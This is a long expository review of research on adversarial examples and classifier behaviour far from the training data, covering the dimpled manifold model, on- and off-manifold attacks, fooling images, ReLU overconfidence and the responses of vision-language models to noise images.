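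Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were undersampled. Fifty million points are sparse on a 499-dimensional surface. A new point on the inner sphere would typically be about 1.2 from the nearest training point, not much closer than two random points are to each other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled the circles densely in their own experiments, and perturbations off the circles still caused misclassifications. Gilmer and colleagues also found that errors on the spheres can disappear with enough data. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points. After training on one million, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short to stay between the spheres.

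It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs. The attack found no errors on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, and Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 to be between 13 and 26. If Guth and colleagues are right that densely textured photographs can vary in thousands of directions, the spheres may be a better model for those images.

Handwritten digits don't fit the spheres well either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors at the far end of a high-variance principal component. The set included 1% of MNIST digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network made errors on 0.7% of digits, yet its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, so the shape of the data doesn't force errors to be so close. When they placed the hypothetical errors at the end of a low-variance component instead, the set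 included only 0.01% of digits and was on average 0.084 away. Errors just outside the data in a low-variance direction can therefore be both very rare and very close, as the off-manifold explanation requires.

### Drawings with a known manifold

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses images that people can judge and whose manifold is known exactly. A program draws a curve in a 60×60 greyscale image, and a network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program turns a list of random numbers into 100 points along the curve and shades the pixels near them. The manifold therefore has at most 200 dimensions, two for each point, while the input space has 3,600.

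To attack a network on the manifold, the researchers changed the random numbers and redrew the curve. They recomputed the correct label, so a changed answer did not count as an error if the curve really had gained or lost a crossing. They trained a standard image network on 66,355,200 curves, using each only once.

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no attack | 98.75% |
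| Ordinary network, strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Ordinary network, pixel changes of length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Network trained with noise, pixel changes of length 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel changes in the third row are very hard to see. For the last row, Kindermans and Staats trained a network on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise typically moved an image by a distance of 4.8, so the thickened manifold easily contained perturbations of length 0.15. Restricting the attack to the manifold and thickening the manifold each removed more than 90% of the errors seen in the third row.

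The on-manifold attack's size limits apply to the random numbers, not the pixels, so they can't be compared directly with 0.15. The researchers tried nine limits, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the table gives the most damaging one, so a tight limit doesn't explain why the attack did so little damage. Larger changes did less damage because they often produced a curve that was easier to classify.

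The remaining on-manifold errors tended to be on hard cases, such as a curve that almost touches itself. Of the curves the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were within the smallest measured distance of a curve with the opposite label, compared with 6% of all curves. On-manifold attacks also succeeded mostly on curves closer than average to the true boundary, whereas the pixel attack succeeded against the ordinary network on easy and hard curves alike.

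Kindermans and Staats then doubled the resolution, which quadrupled the number of pixels but left the family of curves unchanged. Accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the strongest on-manifold attack lowered it only to 98.62%. Yet pixel changes fooled the ordinary network more easily than before. The codimension argument predicts this, since nearly all the added directions lead off the manifold. The result also fits Pope and colleagues' finding that enlarging images barely affects how many examples a classifier needs, because ordinary test images stay on the manifold.

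A perturbation's appearance was a poor guide to how it worked. The perturbations that still fooled the noise-trained network mostly changed meaningful parts of the drawing, but most of their effect came from the component that left the manifold.

Photographs are harder to test than these drawings because nobody has an exact formula for their manifold or can recompute the label of an altered photograph. The network also learned from 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and its accuracy was only about 89% when the researchers used about 32,000 curves. They acknowledge that training with noise protects classifiers much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

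### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that a classifier's boundary lies almost flat against the data manifold, with shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. This would explain why a tiny perturbation can reach the boundary, which is puzzling if the boundary runs between two clusters of images, as far as possible from both, as is usually pictured.

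In this model, the manifold is like a horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with photographs of cats and of guacamole at different places on it. The decision boundary is like a second sheet that passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Moving a cat picture slightly down takes it through the boundary without bringing it closer to a picture of guacamole. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and usually look like noise.

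Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases:

- In the clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the manifold. It starts in a random position, and where it passes high above the sheet, all the images below it get the same label. Training pulls it down towards the images for which that label is wrong. Where it starts below the sheet, training pulls it up.
- In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, training bends the boundary around individual images or groups of images.

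They also think that networks learn to make their output change steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold. With a steep slope, a shallow dent is enough for the network to classify inputs on both sides confidently.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points from a line in a plane and from a plane in three dimensions. They could not draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they measured the average distance from test images to it. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The fall is consistent with clinging, but it would also occur if the network's output became steeper in every direction. They also note that the distance was already small before training.

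### The autoencoder test

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder that encodes each image as $k$ numbers. They changed each number slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed, which gave them $k$ directions in pixel space. They treated these as the directions along the manifold and all directions perpendicular to them as off-manifold.

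They then ran the same attack with and without restrictions on its direction, stopping each run when the network's prediction changed. The CIFAR-10 test used only images of aeroplanes and cars, and the ImageNet test used only images of goldfish and white sharks.

| Images | On-manifold directions | On-manifold length | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Off-manifold ÷ unrestricted | $\sqrt{D/k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
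| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

Forbidding movement along the manifold barely affected the attack, while forbidding movement off it made the perturbations about four to six times as long. This is weaker support for the model than it first appears, because the last column gives roughly what one would expect if the $k$ directions had nothing to do with the manifold. If an output changes at a steady rate, the step needed to change it by a given amount is inversely proportional to its slope in the allowed directions. On average, $k$ random directions contain $k/D$ of the squared slope, so the step must be about $\sqrt{D/k}$ times as long.

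Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of each unrestricted perturbation lay along the manifold. Their results correspond to about 7% of the squared length for MNIST, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 3% for ImageNet, compared with expected shares of 2%, 4% and 2% for random vectors. So the perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the approximate manifold, but mainly because most directions are. The measurements give little support to the claim that training makes networks especially sensitive to perpendicular changes.

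The autoencoder's directions do have some meaning, though. A perturbation restricted to them recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings, making it look more like a bird. Off-manifold perturbations looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold perturbations were too small for people to see.

The photographs also don't lie on the autoencoder's surface. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of an unrestricted adversarial perturbation. The autoencoder's reported average squared error implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is longer than the perturbation. The attack labelled "on-manifold" therefore moves a photograph parallel to a surface that may be farther away than the nearest adversarial example.

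### Attacks along high-variance directions

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In one method, they perturbed the input numbers of an image generator, so that every altered image was one the generator could produce. They compared this with an ordinary attack on the pixels.

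| Images and training | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, generator attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

The generator attack did more damage than the pixel attack to ordinary networks only on CIFAR-10, where the difference was two percentage points. It did far more damage to networks trained on adversarial pixel changes. But only the pixel attack had to stay within a small distance of the original image. The generator attack may have done more damage because it moved images farther, so these results don't show that networks are more vulnerable to changes along the manifold.

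Their other method is a fairer comparison. They treated the highest-variance principal components of each class as the manifold and set the same maximum length for every perturbation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network got 92% of unaltered images right. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 highest-variance components and to 22% when it could use only the 500 lowest-variance ones. With all 3,072 components available, accuracy fell to about 5%.

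The network is thus more vulnerable along 500 high-variance directions than along 500 low-variance ones. But a flat space of 500 dimensions is a very loose approximation of a curved manifold that may have about 20 dimensions. If it does, about 480 of the 500 directions at any photograph would lead off the manifold. An attack restricted to high-variance components can therefore still produce an unnatural image.

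The 22% is also evidence for the off-manifold explanation. The last 500 components contain less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's variance, yet small changes along them were enough to fool the network on most images. Xiao and colleagues' theory also supports this explanation. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed data, ordinary attacks favour the directions in which the data vary least.

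### The directions a network uses to classify

Low-variance components contain much information about an image's class, so a network may have learned to respond to such a direction because it helps with classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) showed in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that attacks largely use the same directions the network uses to classify ordinary images.

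Researchers computed short adversarial perturbations for many images and used a method similar to PCA to find the directions those perturbations had most in common. They then projected ordinary images onto these directions and tested the same network on the results without retraining it. A fairly small number of directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the directions that the perturbations hardly used preserved much less. This test shows what an existing network relies on, unlike the projection experiments, which used newly trained networks.

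Some adversarial directions work on almost any image. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes raised the "frog" score by a similar amount whatever the picture showed, and the network classified a deer with the pattern added as a frog. The score therefore partly measured how much of this pattern an image contained.

If attacks and correct answers depend on the same directions, removing those directions should reduce accuracy as well as vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. The network's accuracy fell from about 58% to 48%, and perturbations computed for the original network changed 42% of its answers instead of 100%. Making the part of each perturbation that survived the resizing ten times as long raised that figure to 88%, although the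 perturbation was still only about 1.5% of the length of the image. Much of the apparent gain in robustness came from using perturbations designed for a different version of the classifier.

These results rule out the idea that attacks on photographs mainly use directions in which natural images have no component, as they would if weights left over from initialization caused the vulnerability. But the perturbations could still leave a curved manifold. Points on a circle vary both horizontally and vertically, and a classifier may need both coordinates, yet a small horizontal step from the rightmost point leaves the circle. Jetley and colleagues pooled perturbations from many images, so their method doesn't show whether a direction that is useful across the collection runs along the manifold at a particular photograph.

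### Training on relabelled adversarial images

An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in 2019 suggests that the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes. Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified version with photographs of cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Perturb each photograph slightly, until the network assigns it to the other class.
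3. Train a second network, from a new random start, on only the perturbed photographs, labelled with the class the first network assigned. Every picture that looks like a cat now has the label "guacamole", and every picture that looks like guacamole has the label "cat".
4. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network classifies many of the ordinary photographs correctly, which is surprising because the labels on its training images never matched their visible content. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict an image's class. In this account, the perturbations added patterns of the class named by the new label, and the second network learned to recognise them.

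Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that doesn't need such patterns. Suppose height is the distance above or below the manifold, so the original photographs are all at height 0. The first network's boundary is at −1 near the cats and +1 near the guacamole, and the network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat. The attack moves the cats down to −2 and the guacamole up to +2. The second network then trains on the lowered cats labelled "guacamole" and the raised guacamole labelled "cat". Its boundary first moves close to these displaced images, then shifts by 1 back toward height 0 to fit their labels. It ends up at −1 near the cats and +1 near the guacamole, the same as the first network's boundary. Ordinary cats at height 0 are above this boundary, so the second network labels them correctly.

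The weakness of this explanation is that a flat boundary at height 0 would be an easier solution for the second network. It would also fit all the training labels, and every training image would be 2 away from it instead of 1. Ordinary photographs would then lie exactly on the boundary, and the network could only guess their labels. Shamir and colleagues therefore have to assume that clinging is strong enough to prevent this.

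The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't depend on this assumption. If ordinary cat images contain a little of the "cat" pattern, they lie slightly above height 0 and ordinary guacamole images lie slightly below it, so even a flat boundary would separate them.

Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, and suggest that non-robust features correspond to directions off the manifold. Since a component that is zero in every natural image can't help to classify natural images, this can be true only if the manifold has some thickness and a photograph's position within that thickness depends on its class. Jetley and colleagues' projections support the view that perturbations use real class information, because the network could still recognise ordinary images reduced to the main directions of attack. Perturbations made for one network also often fool another, which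 Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem for their model. This supports the same view, since networks trained on similar images could easily learn the same faint patterns.

### How the choice of manifold can decide the result

Shamir and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues compared different sets of directions, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with the 2,944 perpendicular to them. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, the larger set would allow perturbations to be $\sqrt{2944/128}$, or 4.8, times shorter. The measured ratio was about 6.1, so most of the off-manifold attack's advantage came from having more directions. Xiao and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing 500 directions with 500. They also left out the middle components, and their "on-manifold"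 set probably includes many directions that the autoencoder test would count as off-manifold.

The researcher's choice of $k$ can therefore change the answer even if the network stays the same. If an autoencoder used 16 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, on-manifold perturbations would be about 14 times as long as unrestricted ones even if the manifold's directions were random. With 1,024 numbers, the factor would be 1.7. To show that the manifold matters, a study would have to find that on-manifold perturbations differ in length from perturbations restricted to the same number of random directions.

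Guth and colleagues' estimates differed widely between plain and densely textured photographs, so a single $k$ is unlikely to suit them all. The same faint noise could move a photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky off the manifold but leave a photograph of gravel on it.

Several defences use a generative model to move an image back towards the learned manifold before classifying it, so they depend on the model approximating the data manifold well. Attackers have defeated such defences. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than to a flaw in the off-manifold explanation. Their results on drawings are consistent with that view, but they had the program that drew the images, and no such program exists for photographs.

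## What classifiers answer on noise and far from the data

Television static clearly lies far from the data manifold, even without an exact description of the manifold. Classifiers usually give static a lower top probability, or confidence, than they give photographs. But anyone who can query a classifier many times can build a meaningless image that gets a confidence near 100%. For a common type of network, almost any input reaches that level when multiplied by a large enough number.

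### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to make fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The algorithm stores one image per class and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored image and change it at random.
2. Run the classifier on the changed image.
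3. If the classifier gives any class a higher probability than it gave that class's stored image, store the new image instead.

Nguyen and colleagues used a method that requires only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. They represented images in two ways. In the first, each pixel was a separate number, initially set at random. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

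| Classifier | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even when it varied each pixel independently, the algorithm found static-like images that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the thousand ImageNet classes with at least 99% confidence. Following the gradient of a class's probability, which requires access to the network's weights, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

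Many of the patterns contained some features of their class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to learn what separates the classes, so an image with a few of those features can score highly without looking like the object.

Two copies of AlexNet trained from different random initial weights predicted the same top class for 64% of the fooling images evolved using one of them. With a thousand classes, unrelated predictions would almost never match, so the training data and the network's design must determine much of the response. But both copies assigned the same class at least 99% confidence for only 6% of the images.

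### Retraining with fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then trained new networks with the pattern images as an extra class, and evolved new images against those networks. After 15 rounds of this on MNIST, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the networks classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images to the training set lowered the network's median confidence on new ones from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can tell generated patterns from photographs more easily than from digits. The retrained network also labelled as "fooling images" 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It had therefore learned to detect the generator's style, which may not protect it against other meaningless images.

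### A repetition on later networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image. Each of its 50,000 steps sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random number and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises.

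| Classifier | Evolved pixels, 8,000 tries per class | Evolved pixels, 50,000 tries | Simple search | Pixels changed by simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The percentages in the middle columns are median confidences. AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2014 mostly because the search stopped too early. About six times as many tries raised the median from 26% to nearly 100%. The newest network, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool, but it dates from 2020, so these results don't show how the best classifiers of 2025 would do. The medians also don't reflect some failed searches. For ResNet-50, the simple search had a median confidence of 98% but a mean of 80%.

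Gupta and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with fooling images as an extra class. ResNet-50's median confidence on evolved pixels fell from 80% to 3%, but the simple search still reached 99.72% when given three times as many tries. They retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, so full retraining might have helped more.

### Random noise and optimised noise

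A fooling image comes from thousands of attempts to raise one probability, so it is weak evidence of the confidence a classifier assigns to random noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured confidence on both random and optimised noise. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing every pixel at random, then blurred them and stretched the contrast. For the optimised version, they followed the gradient to raise the confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

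| Training set | Real test images | Random noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

All figures are average confidences. The optimised images still looked like noise, although the perturbation limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual adversarial limit of 8/255. Almost every noise image therefore has other images within this limit that the classifier labels with high confidence, and testing on random noise alone would badly underestimate the confidence that a search can find.

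Average confidence on random noise also depends on the network and the kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), measured 91% for a network trained on MNIST, about twice the figure in the table. They used a fully connected network and unblurred Gaussian noise, while Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 77%, but a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 97% of the time.

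### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 1

Hein and colleagues proved that a network built from ReLU neurons becomes almost certain of some class far enough out in almost every direction. Once we know which neurons are active (those with a positive input), the rest of the calculation consists of multiplying by weights and adding constants. Among all inputs that activate the same neurons, each class's score is therefore linear, apart from a constant:

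$$z_c(x) = v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

Each such set of inputs is a flat-sided region that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, and the network has only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost regions extend without end because no training data lie beyond them to make the network bend again.

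In the last region, let $k$ be the class whose score grows fastest along the ray. Its lead over another class $c$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_c)\cdot x + (a_k - a_c)$$

The first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed, so the softmax probability of class $k$ tends to 1:

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{c \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_c)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_c)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

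The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_c$ in any region. Two scores can then tie for the fastest growth only along a negligible set of directions, so the result holds for almost every direction. A network whose scores stay constant in an outer region would break the assumption, but Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely after normal training. The proof also covers convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers.

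Suppose a two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) is already in its last region, where the scores are $z_A = 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $z_B = 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.5$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Input | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40.1% |
| 10 | (5, 5) | 2 | 1.5 | 62.2% |
| 100 | (50, 50) | 20 | 10.5 | 99.993% |

At scale 1 the constant 0.5 puts B ahead, but A's score grows faster and eventually exceeds B's. Dividing all the scores by 10 before the softmax, a common way to make classifiers less confident, only means that high confidence in A appears at a larger scale. The probability of A would fall to 72% at scale 100, but it would be above 99.99% again at scale 1,000.

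### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for images

Pixel values can't grow without limit. The image (0.5, 0.5) becomes pure white at a scale of 2, where the probability of A is still only 43%. The classifier assigns every valid image on this ray to class B, so the theorem correctly predicts its answer at infinity but doesn't help predict its answer on valid images.

Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until the confidence of real networks reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images. But when the researchers clipped scaled noise back to the range from 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset had a confidence above 95%. The networks were therefore overconfident inside the cube too, although the theorem does not imply this. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about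 88% of the values to 1, which leaves a mostly white image with scattered darker values.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often become less confident and more alike as inputs move away from the training data. They tend towards the best constant prediction, which is the single output that would give the lowest average loss if the network had to ignore its input:

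$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training set. In CIFAR-10 each of the ten classes gets 10%.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions, and blurred photographs of faces;
- sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and art and clip art of household objects;
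- unfamiliar subtypes of the training classes, in two collections;
- skin images from other countries, and Amazon reviews by other customers.

To measure how much a test set differed from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Its average probability that a test example came from the test set was 0.5 if the sets were indistinguishable and 1 if it could separate them perfectly. They measured how far a classifier's probabilities $p_c$ were from the constant prediction $q_c$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

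$$D = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

With ten equally common classes, $D$ is 1.99 for a confidence of 95%, 0.51 for 50% and 0 for 10%, if the other nine classes share the remainder equally. In general, the easier a test set was to distinguish from the training set, the closer the average output came to the constant prediction. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three losses. With one of these losses, the network also predicted its own margin of error, which grew on unfamiliar inputs, whereas shrinking all outputs towards zero would have reduced it.

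Kang and colleagues' explanation is that, after training, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the features of training images lie. Features are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants added at each layer, which don't vary with the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave nearly the best constant prediction.

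Suppose the ten biases in the last layer are equal and a photograph's features give one class a score 8 points above each of the others. That class then has a probability of 99.7%. If the features shrink to a quarter of their size, the lead falls to 2 points and the probability to 45%. If they shrink to a sixteenth, the lead falls to half a point and the probability to 15%.

### Exceptions to the reversion

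Kang and colleagues report two cases in which outputs moved away from the constant prediction. Adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits made the features larger instead of smaller, probably because the attack aligned them with the weights. In a network that estimated age from faces, speckled noise also made the features larger, although blur made them smaller. The network predicted higher ages as the speckles increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

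The reversion can also be far from complete. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on random noise, which is lower than on photographs but much higher than 10%. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the reversion will happen or how far it will go.

Small demonstrations can be misleading about large networks. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that confidence far from the data tends to stay high in shallow networks with few inputs and to fall in deep networks with many. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) adds that they attributed the remaining failures more to overlapping features than to scores growing without limit. A network maps many inputs to nearly the same features, so an unfamiliar image can have nearly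 the same features as an ordinary photograph.

### Why the results are compatible

Each result describes a different way of moving away from the data. Kang and colleagues changed what an image showed but kept its pixel values in roughly the same range. Hein and colleagues' theorem scales the input without changing its direction. A search for fooling images makes whichever changes raise the classifier's confidence.

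The same network can show all of these effects. In the simplified model that Kang and colleagues analysed, inputs have a length of at most 1. The layers have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. An unfamiliar input might produce an output of 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 50.2%. Multiplying that input by 1,000 raises the output to 10 and the probability to above 99.99%.

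### What shapes an unconstrained output

The training loss doesn't depend on a classifier's output far from the training images. There, the network's architecture determines how the output changes along a ray. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$ over the training images $x_l$. These terms vanish far from all the training images, so every class gets about the same probability.

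Layer normalisation also affects a network's outputs far from the data. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 leaves the result unchanged. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded for any input, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In small experiments, the outputs of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

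The proof relies on gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights fit the training data perfectly but still give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation. Bounded scores can also still give near-certainty, since a lead of 12 points over each of nine other classes gives a probability of 99.99%. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation throughout, yet it was the easiest of the three networks to fool.

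The loss affects which constant an output approaches. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right CIFAR-10 class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction is then −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. The networks declined more often as the images became noisier, although no training image had contained such noise. The constant prediction of a standard classifier is the set of class frequencies, which gives no basis for declining, and standard classifiers almost never declined in tests on four datasets.

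Predictions far from the data still depend partly on chance. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes 100 small networks that differed only in their random seed and whose predictions varied outside the range of the training data.

### Vision-language models on noise and blank images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. Unlike a standard classifier, it can say that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, but models differ greatly in how often they do so.

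In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest radiographs showed particular findings, then replaced every radiograph with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 45% of the 1,852 questions with the noise image and 86% with the cat. All its other answers were "No", as were all answers from Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image.

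The constant "No" resembles a reversion to a constant prediction, but it is also the correct answer to whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia, so this test can't separate the two explanations. A conventional classifier in the same study, which had no way to decline, reported the finding in 77% of questions with the noise image and 84% with the cat.

Models seem to handle a missing image better than a poor one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested three frontier models and found that they rarely declined to answer under standard prompts. They did decline when the image or text was missing, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that models given a completely black video with sound tended not to choose "None of the above" when asked what the video showed, possibly because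 they inferred the picture from the soundtrack.

Older models also answered differently depending on the question. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5, given random noise, correctly answered "No" to 69% of one type of question but only 10% of counterfactual ones. None of these tests used optimised images, so a model that declines to interpret static could still give a confident answer to a meaningless image optimised to produce one.

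## Measuring the region a network confidently assigns to one class

A search that starts from static can usually find an image that a network confidently assigns to any given class, but that doesn't show how much of the input space the network confidently assigns to that class. Salvatore and colleagues collected a million of these images per class and estimated the dimension of each collection. For an ordinary network, the estimate was nearly the full dimension of the input space, whereas photographs of the same class gave 10 or 20. They propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. Their measurements show that almost any image of static has a confidently classified image very close to it. They are much weaker evidence about dimension, because a million unmodified images of static would give almost the same estimates.

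### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a high probability:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) \geq 0.9\}$$

To collect points from this set, they used gradient ascent:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises $\log p(c \mid x)$ fastest.
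3. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches 0.9.

The search sometimes needed momentum or added noise to reach the region that a robust network confidently assigns to a class, and it failed for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks whose defences work by making gradients useless, because sampling from them would have taken far more computation.

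They then applied the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to the samples and to photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Input dimension | Participation ratio, samples | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, samples | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
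| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

CLIP, released in 2021, was trained to match pictures with captions. It turns an image and a text into two vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as belonging to a text if the similarity was at least 0.6. This threshold is demanding, since a photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. They also tried the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples for this prompt had about the same dimension as those for "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like noise.

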